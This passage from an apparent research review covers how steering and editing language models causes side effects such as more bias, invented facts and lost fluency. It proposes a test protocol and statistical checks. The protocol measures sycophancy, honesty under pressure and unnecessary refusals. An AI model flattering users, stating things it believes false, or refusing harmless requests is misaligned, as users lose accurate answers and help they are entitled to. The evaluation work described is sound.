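
Some side effects of steering are hard to predict from the names of the behaviours. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement raised its score on that behaviour by up to 21.2%. Two of the steering methods also made its answers contradict supplied texts less often, but made it show more demographic bias and invent more facts.

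The sycophancy results call for some caution. Each model answered only 110 prompts, and the judge's agreement with people on this family of tests was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.71). Replies also stopped after 64 tokens, so the judge would miss any correction that a polite opening pushed past that limit.

A newer benchmark, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods of making two Gemma 2 models express one of 500 concepts in their replies. The methods included steering and simpler alternatives, such as written prompts and fine-tuning. The 15 measures included TruthfulQA, refusal, bias, mathematics and fluency. No method that edits activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also having larger side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

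The side effects also got worse on unfamiliar prompts. When Yang and colleagues tested the smaller model in four other languages, most of the 13 methods they compared still produced the intended concept about as well as in English. But replies lost more relevance to the user's request under 11 of the methods, and more fluency under 9. A method that seems safe on its developers' own prompts may therefore do more damage on other prompts.

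Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to its goal. Reversing the steering direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they depend on the direction and don't come from slight disturbance in general.

Most of the concepts were not safety properties, so the ranking of methods may differ for honesty or refusal. The overall score also gives eleven losses equal weight, so small changes in the others can hide a large loss of truthfulness. Still, checking how much a prompt can achieve is a sensible first step for anyone who wants a more truthful model.

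### A test protocol

Neither benchmark covers everything that an edit to refusal or truthfulness might damage. The one by Siu and colleagues doesn't measure calibration, and the one by Yang and colleagues doesn't test sycophancy or honesty under pressure. A fuller protocol would run the following tests on both the original and the edited model.

| Test | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Plain requests, and the same requests with an emotional appeal | Unsafe replies and refusals |
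| Harmless lookalikes | Direct questions about sensitive topics, and ordinary tasks with alarming text | Unnecessary refusals |
| Unanswerable questions | Questions about invented people and things, each paired with a real one | Invented answers and admissions of ignorance |
| Free-form truth | TruthfulQA questions that the model answers in its own words | False statements and informative answers, separately |
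| Honesty under pressure | MASK | Statements that contradict the model's own belief, with refusals counted separately |
| Sycophancy | The same question with no opinion, a correct opinion and a false opinion from the user | Changes towards the false opinion and towards the correct one |
| Calibration | Factual questions with and without the option to decline | The gap between confidence and accuracy, and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones |

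Son and colleagues' matched sets would be useful for harmful and unanswerable requests. If an edited model starts to refuse the answerable versions too, it has become more cautious in general.

Researchers should choose the edit's settings using questions that aren't in the final test, and judges shouldn't know which model wrote a reply. Some prompts should use other languages and formats. Testing the edit at several strengths is also worthwhile, because a single strong setting can't show whether the side effect begins before or after the benefit.

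Each edit needs random controls. For a steering direction, one could repeat all the tests with 19 random directions of the same length. An edit no different from these would have the largest side effect of the 20 only one time in 20. But random directions often do less general damage than learned ones of the same length, so a second comparison should use random directions scaled up until they change ordinary replies as much as the edit does. Another good control, used by Yang and colleagues, is to shuffle the labels of the training examples before computing a direction, so that it comes from the same text but no longer represents the intended concept. For fine-tuning with a protected subspace, the equivalent control is to protect random features, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and then run every test, not just the one for harmful requests.

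The tests must also be large enough. Both versions answer the same questions, so the useful information is in the answers that change. If b answers out of n change from true to false and c change from false to true, the fall in truthfulness and its approximate standard error are

fall = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

For Qwen's free answers in the July experiment (b = 115, c = 20, n = 790), the standard error is about 1.5 points, much smaller than the 12.0-point fall. A real loss of 3 points would be much harder to detect. If 17% of answers changed, as in Qwen, a test with TruthfulQA's 817 questions would detect it only a little more than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,500 questions.

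Large tests are also needed to detect rare failures. After Mahmoud and colleagues' repair, Llama gave no unsafe replies to about 300 StrongReject requests, but its true rate of unsafe replies could still be up to about 1%.

A finding of "no significant change" doesn't show that an edit is safe, because a small enough test will never detect a significant change. Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept on each measure, and approve the edit only if the results rule out a larger one. Suppose they would accept a loss of 2 percentage points in truthfulness, and in a test of 100 questions the edit makes five true answers false and five false answers true. The measured change is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 6, so the edit would not pass.
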